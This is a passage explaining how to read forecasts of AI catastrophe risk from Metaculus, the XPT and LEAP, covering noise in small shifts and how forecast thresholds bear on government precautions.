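Changes in the forecasts can also reflect changes in opinion, but small movements are mostly noise. The overall question has shown both 33% and 35% with the same 413 forecasters, so a few revisions were enough to move it by two points. The follow-up forecast on AI and a 95% fall went from 22% in August 2025 to 30% by the end of October, according to Tamay Besiroglu's question page. Even after that rise, it was less than half what it had been a year earlier, so a reader who saw only those two figures could wrongly conclude that fear of AI was rising fast. A change deserves attention if it is large, lasts for many months and appears on a question with hundreds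 of forecasters. Even then, it may be due more to different people forecasting than to people changing their minds.

The forecasts can't supply a precise probability. Multiplying 35% by 25% gives an 8.75% chance of an AI catastrophe, but there is no good reason to trust even the first digit. How much this matters depends on the decision. If a government would pay for a precaution whenever the risk from AI by 2100 was above 1%, it could go ahead, because the median forecasts from Metaculus, the XPT and LEAP are all at least 2%. If the precaution were worth paying for only above 5%, the government would have to examine the arguments behind the forecasts, because the XPT's superforecasters put the risk below that threshold and its experts put it above.
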